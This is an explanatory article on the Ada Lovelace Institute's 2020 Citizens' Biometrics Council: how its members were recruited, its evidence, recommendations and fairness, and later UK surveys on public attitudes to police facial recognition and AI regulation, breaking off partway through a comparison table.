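# The Ada Lovelace Institute's Citizens' Biometrics Council and its public deliberation on AI

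## The institute, the dispute over facial recognition and the choice of how to involve the public

The Citizens' Biometrics Council was a group of 50 members of the British public who met between February and October 2020 to decide what is acceptable in the use of biometric technologies. These technologies use data about the body or behaviour, such as a face, voice or fingerprint, to identify or classify people. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London that studies how data and AI affect people and society, convened the Council and published its recommendations in March 2021. The Council used public deliberation, in which members of the public learn about an issue, question experts, discuss it and reach conclusions.

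The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, announced the Ada Lovelace Institute in March 2018 and committed £5 million to it over five years. According to the institute's *Our funders*, eight organisations helped to set it up, including the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science) and techUK, the trade association of British technology companies. The institute has also received money from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Health Foundation and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation. Because the institute often comments on technology companies, it is relevant that *Our funders* lists techUK as a founding partner and not as a funder.

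The founding announcement promised practical solutions "informed by public deliberation". The institute also runs surveys, commissions legal research and argues for particular policies. In its May 2026 report, *Measuring Up*, it argued that British policymakers write principles and frameworks for AI in public services but give far less attention to whether these work (Horton, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, 2026).

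### Verification, identification and categorisation

Most of the dispute concerned facial recognition. *Countermeasures*, a policy report for the institute (Chang, 2022), describes how it works. A camera picks out a face, and software turns it into a set of data points, called a faceprint, and compares this with one or more stored faceprints. The result is a degree of similarity, never a certainty, so whoever runs the system has to choose a threshold above which two faceprints count as a match. A lower threshold produces more false matches, but a higher one misses more of the people the operator is looking for.

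Chang sorts biometric systems by what the operator wants to know:

- **Verification** (is this the person claimed?) compares one face with one record. A phone does this when its owner unlocks it, and so does an airport gate that checks a traveller against the photograph in the passport chip.
- **Identification** (who is this?) compares an unknown face with a whole database. The Southern Co-op supermarket chain used live cameras in some English shops to look for "customers of interest".
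- **Categorisation** (what kind of person is this?) infers a trait such as gender, mood or ability from a face, a voice or a way of walking. The science is often weak: a large review of the psychological literature found no standard, universal link between outward expression and inner emotion.

Police forces mostly want facial recognition for identification. In live facial recognition, they scan the faces of people passing a camera and immediately compare them with a watchlist. In retrospective facial recognition, they compare a recorded image with a database of faces after an event. Because nearly everyone who passes a live camera is not on the watchlist, even a low error rate can produce many false alerts. If a system wrongly flagged one in a thousand of these people, a crowd of 50,000 would produce about 50 false alerts, however few wanted people were in it.

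British data protection law gives biometric data its strongest protection only when someone processes the data to identify a particular person, so a system that estimates a shopper's mood without identifying the shopper can fall under weaker rules. The Council's report defined biometrics only in terms of identification, while Chang's definition a year later also included categorisation.

### The dispute in 2019 and 2020

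South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police trialled facial recognition in public places from 2016, as Peppin recounts in *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021), the project's report. Supporters saw a camera that could pick a serious offender out of a crowd as an extension of the fingerprint and DNA matching that police had done for decades. Critics replied that a fingerprint search starts with a suspect or a crime scene, whereas a live camera scans everybody, often without their knowledge.

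Accuracy was a separate complaint. Researchers had shown that many leading facial recognition algorithms were less accurate for ethnic minorities and women, particularly Black women. A false match can lead to a police stop, so the errors would most affect people who already had reason to distrust the police. Engineers can reduce that gap, and Chang expected that they might, but also pointed out that a police force can use a perfectly accurate system to over-police a marginalised community, so better technology may increase the worry about surveillance.

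In 2019 the institute called for a moratorium, a temporary halt until the country had established the social, ethical and legal conditions for responsible use. It then ran a national survey called *Beyond Face Value*, commissioned an independent legal review from the barrister Matthew Ryder, and began to plan the Council. The institute had therefore taken a public position before it asked anyone to deliberate. This is a good reason to examine closely who chose the evidence and the speakers, though it does not discredit the exercise.

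In August 2020, while the Council's workshops were on hold because of the pandemic, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition was unlawful. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, had brought the case with the civil rights group Liberty. The court found "fundamental deficiencies" in the legal framework, which left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras. It also found that the force had not done enough to check the software for bias by race or sex. The court did not accept that the force's use of the technology had been disproportionate, and it did not ban the technology.

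The ruling therefore left a force free to try again under better rules. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, the former Biometrics Commissioner and the former Surveillance Camera Commissioner had also argued that the law was no longer fit for purpose. In the United States, after the Black Lives Matter protests, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had said they would stop or limit police use of their systems. In Peppin's account, nobody had consulted the public at any length.

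### What a survey, a consultation and a deliberation can show

Paul Wiles, Biometrics Commissioner until 2020, thought that public sentiment should inform any test of the public interest, but that simple opinion surveys were a poor way to measure it. He thought people first needed a debate that gave them evidence and arguments. This supports using deliberation, though each of the common methods of involving the public can do something the others cannot.

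Surveys measure how common a view is, how this differs between groups and how it changes over time. Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023) note in *What do the public think about AI?*, an evidence review for the institute, that survey answers capture immediate attitudes, which rest on very uneven knowledge. Closed questions also reveal little about why someone holds a view. And a sample large enough to represent the nation can include too few of the people most affected. For this reason, the institute could conclude little about Black or Asian respondents from its 2023 survey of attitudes to AI, which it ran with the Alan Turing Institute.

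In a formal consultation, a public body publishes a proposal and invites comments. This can bring in expertise and objections that officials had missed. English courts hold public bodies to the Gunning Principles, which the Ada Lovelace Institute sets out in *Participatory data stewardship* (2021), its main guide to public involvement. A body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give people enough information to consider them intelligently, allow adequate time, and take the responses conscientiously into account.

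A consultation still doesn't measure public opinion, because the respondents choose themselves and some may be bots. In 2023 the British government received almost 120,000 responses to a consultation on youth vaping and its plans for a smoke-free generation. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that the health department classified 77% of them as bot-generated, nearly all opposing restrictions on vapes, and excluded them from its analysis. (The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) gives the figure as 76%.) Even with every bot removed, the replies would show which arguments people had made, but not how many people in the country agreed with them.

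Deliberation shows what people conclude once they have had time, evidence and the chance to question those who know more. It also records their reasons, which someone drafting a rule about watchlists needs. But deliberation is expensive, because organisers have to pay for weekends of facilitated work. The demand on participants' time also shuts some people out, and the process is slow, which is a drawback when police forces are already putting up cameras.

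The Council was a mini-public, a small group chosen to reflect the diversity of a population and asked to deliberate. Peppin writes that such groups can never be statistically representative and should not aim to be. Fifty people are too few to estimate public opinion precisely, even if they are chosen at random. If 30 members of a simple random sample of 50 had backed a ban, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 14 percentage points, so support in the population could be anywhere from 46% to 74%. A random sample of 1,000 would reduce the margin to 3 points.

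Even the wide range would overstate how precisely the Council's views measured public opinion. The institute recruited members to fit a spread of ages, ethnicities, incomes, attitudes to data and other characteristics, rather than drawing them at random, and took care to include groups whom biometric systems treat worse. The members then talked to one another for months, so their final views were not 50 independent opinions. By the end they also knew far more about biometrics than the public did, which was the purpose of the exercise but meant that their views no longer represented what the public thought at the time. A varied membership does make it less likely that a serious objection goes unheard, and when people who began far apart settle on the same condition, that is some evidence that the reasons for it are good.

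### The institute's five levels of participation

*Participatory data stewardship*, published in September 2021 after the Council had reported, gives the fullest account of how the institute thinks about these choices. It draws on more than 100 cases and on the "ladder of citizen participation" that Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on planning, published in 1969. Arnstein ranked methods of participation by how much power they give people. The institute's version has five levels, each with a promise from the organisation that holds the data. The promises below are paraphrased from *Participatory Data Stewardship* (2022), a write-up of the framework by the Data Ethics Club, a discussion group.

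| Level | What the organisation promises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To tell people how it governs their data | Helsinki and Amsterdam published registers of the AI systems the cities use, open to anyone |
| Consult | To listen to concerns and hopes and respond to them | CityVerve, a "smart city" project in Manchester, drew 1,000 people to workshops |
| Involve | To make sure that concerns and hopes directly shape data governance | The Danish Board of Technology held conferences at which citizens heard experts and reported to parliament |
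| Collaborate | To seek people's advice on design and use it where possible | The Wellcome Trust piloted a mental-health databank with young people in India, South Africa and the UK |
| Empower | To help carry out what people themselves decide | Salus Coop, a health-data cooperative in Barcelona, wrote its data licence together with citizens |

The Danish example had the clearest effect. Citizens on two panels proposed that the state should not fund food irradiation or genetic modification, and the Danish parliament endorsed both proposals. The institute gives attendance figures for CityVerve but names no decision that changed. Salus Coop gave people the most control. Its licence restricts members' data to non-commercial health research with free publication of the results, and members can withdraw or change the terms at any time. But cooperatives of this kind struggle to find money and tend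 to attract people with time to spare. At the level of collaboration, the institute had found no successful pilot that built deliberation into the running of a data-sharing partnership.

The institute thinks openness and a decent consultation may be enough where public support is already strong, without the upper levels of participation. It sees deliberation as suited to contested uses without settled rules, which is a fair description of facial recognition in 2020. It lists the Council among its examples of "involve".

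That placement is a little generous. It implies a promise that people's concerns will directly shape how data is governed, but the institute governed no police database and wrote no law. Field Reid and colleagues gave a better account two years later. In their comparison of methods, a citizens' jury or assembly can count as involving, collaborating or empowering, depending on how far a decision-maker has built it into the decision. On this view, the level depends on what happens to the recommendations afterwards, so it can't be judged from the design of the workshops alone.

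### Participation without power

Arnstein dismissed consultation as tokenism because it carried no promise of a shift in power, and wrote of the "empty ritual of participation". The objection has since become sharper. If an authority has already decided, asking the public wastes people's time and also lets the authority present its decision as one that the public helped to make. The Open Data Institute (ODI) calls "participation-washing" a common concern in data projects.

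The institute's own example is Toronto, where Waterfront Toronto, a public development body, partnered with Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, to build a data-driven district. The partners then offered residents a civic data trust so they could help govern the data. Residents could discuss the terms of the scheme, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted the partnership. The offer failed to reassure them, and the project collapsed.

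Evidence from companies that build AI gives the objection more support. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners and experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees liked the idea and thought it could help make AI beneficial to society. But in practice it was expensive, scattered across teams and hard to apply to products without a definite use, and it gave participants no power over decisions. Twelve interviews cannot show how common these problems are across the industry, and the labs have changed a great deal since 2023. Still, the interviewees had some interest in the subject, so one would expect them to be more positive about it than most.

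The institute accepts much of the criticism. *Participatory data stewardship* warns that consultation can "legitimate decisions that would have been made regardless". Its first remedy is for an organisation to say at the start which level of participation it is offering, so that nobody mistakes a request for comments for a share in the decision. The organisation should also ask people early, while refusal is still possible, and later explain which advice it took and which it rejected. The institute presents participation as an addition to legal rights, not a replacement for them, so that people keep their protection even when an authority ignores their advice. The institute's own aims, as given in *Public Participation & Research*, include working with decision-makers who are committed to responding to the results.

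The more ambitious remedy is to make deliberation a permanent part of government. Field Reid and colleagues point to standing arrangements in Paris, the German-speaking region of Belgium and the London borough of Newham, and to Ireland, where deliberations have led to policy changes. The idea has since gained support. A report from Edinburgh, described in DDI's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, proposes a standing, properly funded citizens' assembly on AI for the UK. The institute also supports the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizens' deliberation into international AI governance.

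However, even a permanent body may not last. The Danish Board of Technology had a statutory duty, an annual subsidy and direct access to parliament, but parliament abolished it in 2011. Field Reid and colleagues concede that deliberations need political will to have consequences, and that one reason deliberations fail is that governments do not act on their recommendations. This answers the objection only in part, because a research institute cannot supply political will. In 2020 the institute could promise the Council's members a fair hearing and a published report, but it would then have to persuade ministers, regulators and police forces to act.

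## How the Citizens' Biometrics Council was run and what it recommended

The institute began planning the Council in September 2019. It hired Hopkins Van Mil, a company that specialises in public dialogue, to recruit the members and run the discussions. The institute set the objectives, found the evidence and speakers, analysed the discussions and wrote the report. It wanted to know what an informed public expects of biometric technologies, what would make them trustworthy and what people would consider unacceptable.

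Peppin (2020), in *What is or isn't OK when it comes to biometrics?*, recounts how staff turned these aims into a question and put it to the members at the opening weekends in February 2020. The members rejected it, saying that the language was too complicated and that it was at least two questions in one. They suggested alternatives, and the institute adopted one: what is or isn't OK when it comes to the use of biometrics? The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) describes this as a question the members devised themselves. They did devise the wording, but the institute had chosen the subject. The new version was easier to answer and left members free to say that some uses are never acceptable. It also covered everything from unlocking a phone to scanning a crowd, so the answers varied widely too.

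### Choosing the 50 members

The council's size was a compromise. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How to make a Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021), a citizens' jury of 20 to 30 people might not have done justice to so broad a topic, an assembly of 100 or more risked losing focus, and a council was the most the institute could afford. The names of these formats have no fixed meaning. For example, *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper that proposes using mini-publics to govern data, uses "citizens' council" for groups of about 15 people who meet for a day or two.

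The institute sought 60 people, half from around Bristol and half from around Manchester. It chose these areas because their populations are diverse, members could travel to the workshops easily, and it wanted to avoid a London bias. A market research agency looked for people who fit the institute's specification rather than selecting them at random. The specification also covered disability, stage of life, and whether people lived in a town or the country. The institute deliberately over-represented some groups whom biometric systems might harm more. It paid members for each workshop because many people cannot afford to give up their weekends without pay.

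The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making*, based on a study of nearly 300 such exercises, recommend instead that organisers draw names at random and then select from them to match the population, so that everyone has an equal chance of taking part. A lottery also makes it harder for an organiser or agency to pick people who are likely to agree with it, a protection the Council lacked.

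### Evidence, speakers and oversight

Most members had thought about biometrics only occasionally before they joined. At the first weekend they each brought a picture or newspaper cutting on the subject, and staff from the institute and the ICO then explained what biometrics are and how the law treats them. In Bristol, people from law enforcement also described their experiments with voice and facial recognition. On the Sunday, members discussed invented scenarios, such as a gym that admits people by their faces and an airport that analyses how travellers walk. They also questioned two companies that develop biometric systems, Yoti and Digital Barriers. Members were to discuss the social, ethical and political questions in a second round and write their recommendations in a third.

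Staff brought together sources and speakers with conflicting views and let the members question all of them. They did not think they could write neutral briefing material, because anyone who summarises evidence also interprets it. Peppin lists 14 speakers. Three worked for Yoti or Digital Barriers, two for the ICO, one for the Metropolitan Police and one for the office of the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner. Paul Wiles and Tony Porter, the former biometrics and surveillance camera commissioners, also spoke. Only one speaker, Griff Ferris of Big Brother Watch, came from a group that campaigns against surveillance.

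An oversight group advised on the topics, the evidence and whether the process was balanced. Its members came from the ICO, Yoti, the Metropolitan Police, University College London, the University of Essex and The Engine Room, a non-profit.

### The Community Voices groups

The institute also convened three Community Voices groups, one each for people from minority ethnic groups, LGBTQI+ people and disabled people. Each had between seven and twelve members, whom Hopkins Van Mil found through charities and community groups. The groups met for about two hours before the Council began, to say what it should discuss, and again after it finished, to comment on the findings. At least one person from each group also sat on the Council.

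The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Making visible the invisible* (2020) reports what people said at these workshops in Bristol, Brighton and Manchester. Several participants in Bristol described bad experiences with the police, and one feared above all that officers would misidentify people. A participant in Brighton said of airport scanners, "My body will tell you I'm trans whether I want to or not." One in Manchester pointed out that voice assistants do not always work for people with speech impairments. Making these systems more accurate on average might help people with speech impairments, but it would not address the Brighton participant's complaint that the scanner reveals too much.

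### The move online and the 60 hours

When Britain went into lockdown in March 2020, the Bristol group had finished two of its three weekends and the Manchester group one. The institute postponed the rest, hoping to resume in person, but reconvened both groups on Zoom in September and October for sessions of up to two hours. Members could no longer sketch ideas together on paper, but they didn't have to travel, and speakers could join for a short slot. The institute avoided virtual whiteboards because they might have put off people new to such tools. Some members dropped out and the institute recruited a few more. In the end, 50 people had attended most of the workshops and helped write the recommendations.

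The original timetable ran from 10:00 to 16:00 on both days of three weekends, so each of the Council's two groups was due to meet for 36 hours, including breaks. Peppin gives the length of the workshops as 60 hours, which the Ada Lovelace Institute describes as the total for both groups. On that reading, each group met for about 30 hours on average.

The OECD recommends at least four full days in person unless organisers can justify less. The Bristol group had four before the lockdown, while the Manchester group had two, and Storm Ciara disrupted those. Peppin found no notable difference in the topics and themes the two groups discussed, which suggests Manchester's lost time did not matter much.

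The pandemic also changed what members talked about. They compared biometrics with the government's test and trace scheme and worried about immunity passports, and some were more willing to give up privacy for public health. One said that surveillance for national security, "and now COVID", did not bother them much. Members might have answered differently without the pandemic.

### The recommendations

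In the final workshops, members worked in small groups and wrote statements in their own words. The institute sorted these under six headings, with advice from some members and from the oversight group.

| Heading | Statements | What members asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight, legislation and regulation | 9 | A biometrics law with real penalties, an independent body that issues licences, an ethics committee, and no large-scale use until laws are in place |
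| Data management | 4 | Better security, deletion of data when a customer leaves, and no sharing between companies |
| Proportionality across different contexts | 3 | No use for social control and a proper definition of national security |
| Bias, discrimination and accuracy | 6 | High accuracy from the outset, removal of racial bias, and more diverse datasets and developers |
| Consent and opt out | 5 | Clear consent, especially for commercial uses, with possible exceptions for health and national security |
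| Transparency | 4 | Plain information about what data an organisation holds and for how long, and a way to investigate its use |

That makes 31 statements, although the Ada Lovelace Institute later counted 30, and some passages appear under two headings. Many are specific. One group wanted a "Biometrics Act 2020", reviewed every year, under which offenders could go to prison and every company using biometrics would have a "Biometrics Officer". Another wanted the independent body to "have some teeth" and cited the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British finance, as a model. A third proposed that the penalty for selling data exceed the profit from the sale.

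The statements are a range of conclusions rather than a consensus, because the institute wanted to record every member's ideas and did not ask the whole Council to agree on a short list. This protected minority views, but the list does not show whether 5 members or 45 supported a given statement, so a vote would have been more useful to an official looking for a mandate. The OECD, by contrast, advises organisers to help participants find common ground for collective recommendations, and *From Clicks to Consensus* describes high rates of agreement as typical of mini-publics.

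For policymakers, the institute condensed the list into three clusters: more comprehensive law, an independent and authoritative oversight body, and minimum standards for design and use. The clusters were the institute's own summary, although it showed them to some of the members, the Community Voices groups and the oversight group. News coverage soon omitted this distinction. Research Live's *Stronger regulation required for biometrics* reported that the Council had "made three recommendations", and Biometric Update's *It's all about trust when the public discusses biometric surveillance* put the Council's recommendations under the same three headings.

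The recommendations also became weaker when the institute condensed them. Some members demanded perfect accuracy, but the institute's version requires organisations to reduce errors "as much as possible" before deployment. Members also wanted an independent body with powers to license and punish, but the institute thought it more practical to strengthen an existing office, such as the new combined Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner.

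### Where members disagreed

Members judged a use of biometrics largely by who benefited from it. They found unlocking a phone or proving one's identity to a bank uncontroversial, but disagreed about using biometrics at gyms. One member liked not having to remember a card ("your face is always on you"), while another thought it would save little time and doubted that gyms could keep such personal data safe.

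The recommendations record "mixed views" on crime prevention. The group that wrote this statement could accept cameras watching crowds outside a railway station, but objected to body-worn cameras because they disproportionately affect Black people and other ethnic minorities. Some members thought that public safety should always come before individual rights. Others asked who decides what goes on a watchlist, and one wondered whether attending an Extinction Rebellion climate protest would be enough to put someone on it. Members also disagreed about stop and search, the police power to search people in the street. One asked whether facial recognition might be less biased than officers are, and another replied, in effect, that adding it to a power the police had abused would not make young Black men trust the police more.

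Members argued that if a website has to ask for consent before it stores a cookie, a shop should surely have to ask before it scans a face. But they saw that this would not work in policing, because people who intended to break the law would opt out. Some therefore proposed that broad public approval could replace individual consent where health or safety was at stake, provided that the use was proportionate and properly overseen. Under one statement, however, using biometrics is "not ok" unless informed consent is at the heart of the design. Taken literally, that would rule out any police use of live facial recognition, while other statements make exceptions for health and national security.

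### Why 99% accuracy is a poor standard

Members also set incompatible targets for accuracy. In one statement they asked for 99% in police uses and at least 95% elsewhere, and in another they demanded 100%. These figures reflected a reasonable fear of what happens to people whom a system misidentifies, but a single percentage is a poor way to protect them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a live system wrongly flags 1% of people who are not on the watchlist. If 50,000 people pass the camera and 10 of them are on the list, the system will produce about 500 false alerts (49,990 × 0.01). Even if it also flags all 10 people on the list, about 98% of its alerts will be wrong. A system that never raised an alert would classify 49,990 of the 50,000 people correctly, which is 99.98% accuracy and above the members' target for the police.

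Police systems now produce far fewer false alerts than this, but a single figure can still mislead. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces, or about ten people. The force made 962 arrests after using the cameras in the year to September 2025, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Its false alert rate per face was also about 0.0003%, even though every alert was wrong.

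An overall rate also does not show who bears the errors. Eight of ten false alerts by the Metropolitan Police involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, which is fair, but so few cases cannot rule out bias either. A system could also meet a 99% target and still fail the same person every time. A Council member with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, explained that their phone never read their fingerprint correctly and that the facial palsy the syndrome can cause ruled out facial recognition too.

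A workable standard would therefore set separate limits for false alerts and missed matches, define whether the percentage is of faces or of alerts, and require results for different groups of people. It would also need "a way of challenging false results", as one member asked. South West Londoner reports that police held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes and demanded his fingerprints, although he had shown them several identity documents to prove he was not the person on their watchlist.

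Some speakers asked the members to imagine a system that made no mistakes. Most members thought this changed little, because accurate systems need safeguards too.

### How fair was the process?

The institute was not a neutral host. The Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* announced the Council alongside the institute's call for a moratorium, and quoted its director, Carly Kind, as saying that the UK was "not ready for facial recognition technology". Kind presented the pause as making room for informed public debate. The ICO supported the Council, Hopkins Van Mil ran the discussions, and the oversight group could object to slanted evidence. But the institute chose the speakers and interpreted the results, whereas the OECD advises that a team at arm's length from the commissioning body should have the final say over the process.

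The members did not simply adopt the institute's position. According to Peppin, they thought the problem needed more than either "sweeping bans" or gradual changes to existing rules. This is the institute's own reading, but the statements support it: none calls for a permanent ban on facial recognition, and several accept its use in some settings. One opposes large-scale use until laws are in place, which is close to the institute's moratorium. Members may have reached this view because the evidence supported it or because the institute had framed the problem that way. *From Clicks to Consensus* cites research that elites cannot easily manipulate mini-publics through framing, which makes the first explanation more likely but does not prove it.

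Others could complain of the opposite bias. Julie Dawson of Yoti, Ali Shah of the ICO and Lindsey Chiswick, then head of intelligence and covert policing at the Metropolitan Police, sat on the oversight group and also spoke to the Council, so they were helping to judge the balance of a programme in which they appeared. Chiswick also reviewed the draft report. Big Brother Watch supplied a speaker but had no seat on the group.

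It would have been better to keep the speakers off the oversight group, though there are reasons to include people like them. The OECD wants different viewpoints on an oversight board, and a police force that has helped to check the evidence will find it harder to dismiss the conclusions. The group only gave advice, and it also included academics and The Engine Room. Ed Bridges, who had won the court case against South Wales Police, was one of the report's reviewers. The Council's members asked for licences, fines and prison sentences, so the industry and the police do not seem to have captured them.

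The LGBTQI+ group complained that the Council had paid more attention to racial injustice than to prejudice against gay and transgender people. This complaint has more support in the recommendations: two of the 31 statements name Black people and ethnic minorities, and none mentions sexuality, gender identity or disability. Peppin suggests that racial injustice may have received more attention because the Black Lives Matter protests were in the news, but also quotes a participant who thought that some people were uncomfortable with LGBT issues and met them with silence. The institute had set up a separate group to prevent this, invited its comments on the findings and published the criticism. But the separate groups met only twice, for two hours each time, once before the Council and once after it, so they had little chance to change its discussions while they were going on.

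An outside evaluation could have answered some of these doubts. The institute commissioned one from Ursus Consulting, which observed workshops and planning meetings and collected feedback from members and speakers. Peppin wrote in 2021 that the findings would be published separately, but searches have not turned them up. The main source on whether members felt steered, or whether quieter people got a proper hearing, is therefore still the organisation that designed the Council.

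## What the institute's surveys and other public dialogues found

The Council's statements did not show how many people outside the workshops would have agreed with them, but the institute already had survey data on facial recognition. In July 2019, it surveyed 4,109 UK adults for *Beyond Face Value*, and a majority wanted restrictions on the technology's use, according to the institute's *Fostering an informed public dialogue*. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing in England and Wales, reported in a later summary, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), that about 70% also supported police use in criminal investigations.

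The 2019 figures are now mostly of historical interest, because they predate the Bridges judgment and the pandemic. But later surveys have found the same combination of views, and people who disagree about what the public wants often cite different parts of it.

### Two national surveys of attitudes to AI

The institute ran its next survey with the Alan Turing Institute and widened the subject from facial recognition to AI. In a 2022 government survey, only 13% of respondents said they could fully explain what AI is, so the two institutes described 17 specific uses, from unlocking a phone to autonomous weapons. For each use, they asked how beneficial people thought it would be and, separately, how much it concerned them. *How do people feel about AI?* reports the answers of 4,010 adults in Great Britain, drawn at random from a standing panel in November and December 2022.

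To keep the questionnaire to about 20 minutes, the researchers asked each person about only nine of the 17 uses. Everyone considered phone unlocking and then either border control or policing, so about half the sample answered the questions on police facial recognition. Only 90 respondents were Black, so perhaps 45 of them answered those questions. A result from 45 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, even in a simple random sample, which is why the institute could conclude so little about Black respondents. In *How do people feel about AI?*, a talk on the two surveys, Modhvadia acknowledged that the split design had made it easier for such views to be missed.

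The second survey, in October and November 2024, was meant to correct this. The institutes recruited extra people who had low incomes, had few digital skills, or were Black or Asian. They weighted the answers so that these groups counted towards the national figures in proportion to their share of the population. They also put every question to every respondent, so they cut the list to eight uses: police facial recognition, welfare eligibility, cancer risk, loan repayment risk, general chatbots such as ChatGPT, mental health chatbots, robotic care assistants and driverless cars.

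The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* describes how hard the extra recruitment was. The institute had assessed nine survey providers, and the panel it chose had only 353 Black members. It invited all of them and 198 took part, about half the 380 it had wanted. With 198 people, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, small enough to detect a large difference. But the ethnic categories are still crude, because "Asian" covers people of Bangladeshi and of Chinese descent, whose experience of the police may have little in common.

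| | 2022 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 4,010 adults in Great Britain | 3,513 adults in the UK |
| Panel | Kantar Public Voice | NatCen Opinion Panel |
| Uses of AI | 17, with nine put to each person | Eight, all put to everyone |
| Black respondents | 90 | 198 |
| Asian respondents | 261 | 433 |
| Think police facial recognition is beneficial | 86% | 91% |
| Worry that it will lead to false accusations | 54% | 54% |
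| Worry that police will rely on it too much | 46% | 57% |
| Worry that it will gather and share personal information | 38% | 56% |
| Say laws would make them more comfortable with AI | 62% | 72% |

More people saw a benefit in police facial recognition than in any other use on the 2024 list, including cancer detection (86%), but 39% were concerned about it. The institute calculates a net score by subtracting each person's level of concern from the level of benefit they see. The average for police facial recognition fell from 1.23 to 1.17 between the surveys. The largest increase was in worry about personal data, which more accurate cameras would not reduce, while fear of false accusations did not grow.

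Concern was much higher among Black respondents (57%) and Asian respondents (52%) than in the population as a whole. When the institute used a regression to hold other characteristics, such as income, age and education, constant, being Black no longer had a statistically significant effect on the net score. Part of the gap may therefore reflect income or general attitudes to technology, though a sample of 198 may also have been too small to detect a real effect.

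It is tempting to think that people would worry less if they knew more. The surveys give little support for this where facial recognition is concerned. In 2022, people with degrees and people who felt well informed about new technology were less likely than others to think that its benefits outweighed their concerns. In 2024, people who had heard of a use of AI generally viewed it more favourably, but police facial recognition was one of two exceptions. (Since 90% of people had heard of it, there were few unaware respondents to compare them with.)

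### The rise from 62% to 72%

In both surveys, the institutes asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with AI, and let them pick several answers. In 2024, laws and regulations were the most common choice, ahead of a procedure for appealing against an AI system's decision (65%). The share choosing laws and regulations had risen by ten points since the previous survey. Sampling error could produce a difference of two or three points between surveys of this size, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

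However, the surveys themselves also changed between 2022 and 2024. The two samples came from different panels, and the second included Northern Ireland, although only 4% of respondents lived there, too few to account for the rise. The researchers also added a sentence about systems that generate text and images to their definition of AI. People who had just been thinking about robotic vacuum cleaners in 2022 may have felt less need for a law than people who had been thinking about mental health chatbots in 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls the comparisons indicative of trends and not conclusive.

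A real change is still plausible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after the first survey began, and 40% of the public had used such a tool by late 2024. Concern also rose for all six uses that appeared in both surveys, including from 44% to 59% for welfare eligibility.

It is less clear what the 72% wanted. *License to build* (Parker, 2025) gives the wording of the 2022 option as laws "that prohibit certain uses of technologies and guide the use of all AI technologies". Someone who wanted a ban on live facial recognition would have chosen this option, and so would someone who wanted only official guidance. The answer also doesn't show that people think existing law is inadequate, since few members of the public know what it is.

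The national average also covers people with very different politics. In *Artificial intelligence*, written for the British Social Attitudes series, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) examined how political orientation shapes attitudes to AI and its regulation. They argue that AI is "not politically neutral" because it raises questions about power and equity. People who want regulation may therefore want it for different reasons, and might not support the same bill.

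### The December 2025 polling

The institute followed up with a poll on AI regulation, publishing the results on or about 5 December 2025. This was a day after the technology secretary had effectively ruled out a general AI bill, as Hersey (2025) reported in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% of the 1,928 UK adults polled said it was important that AI is regulated independently, and only 1% thought it "not at all" important.

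CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported this as 89% support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers". Parker reports the powers as separate findings: 89% wanted government or regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful tools, 85% wanted them to be able to remove such tools from public access, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. The magazine's summary is fair to the results as a whole, but it makes the 89% figure sound more specific than it was.

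Independent regulation is also easy to agree with when the question mentions no trade-off, so the questions that did mention one are more informative. Almost three-quarters wanted limits or bans on some uses of AI for ethical or social reasons, even if that meant giving up an economic benefit. Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if this meant lighter rules. 89% agreed that AI products should not be rolled out until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". That phrase is vague, though, and people might have answered differently if the product had been a new test for cancer.

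These were still the institute's main figures in September 2026. That month, the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) released a podcast, *Attitudes to... AI*, with a guest from the institute, and directed listeners to the 2025 studies. The headline of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from the same month, suggests that the earlier surveys may now understate public concern.

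### How 91%, 59% and 24% can describe the same public

In January 2025, about two months after the institute's second survey, the Home Office commissioned its own. It covered 3,920 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales, again drawn at random from a panel. The sample included extra respondents from ethnic minorities and from South Wales, where the local police force has led the use of facial recognition. Unlike the institute, the Home Office distinguished between the kinds of police facial recognition and described a scenario for each.

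In the scenario for live facial recognition, a camera on a police van scans passers-by and compares them with a watchlist. The system alerts an officer to a possible match with a suspect, and the officer reviews the match before approaching the person. The description does not mention false alerts, how the police choose the names on the watchlist or what happens to the images of everyone else, all of which members of the Council had worried about.

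Of those who read it, 88% found this use at least sometimes acceptable (24% always, 35% usually and 29% sometimes), while 8% chose "never" and 4% were unsure. The table shows these answers alongside others from the two surveys.

| Question | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Institute: how beneficial is facial recognition for policing? | Beneficial | 91% |
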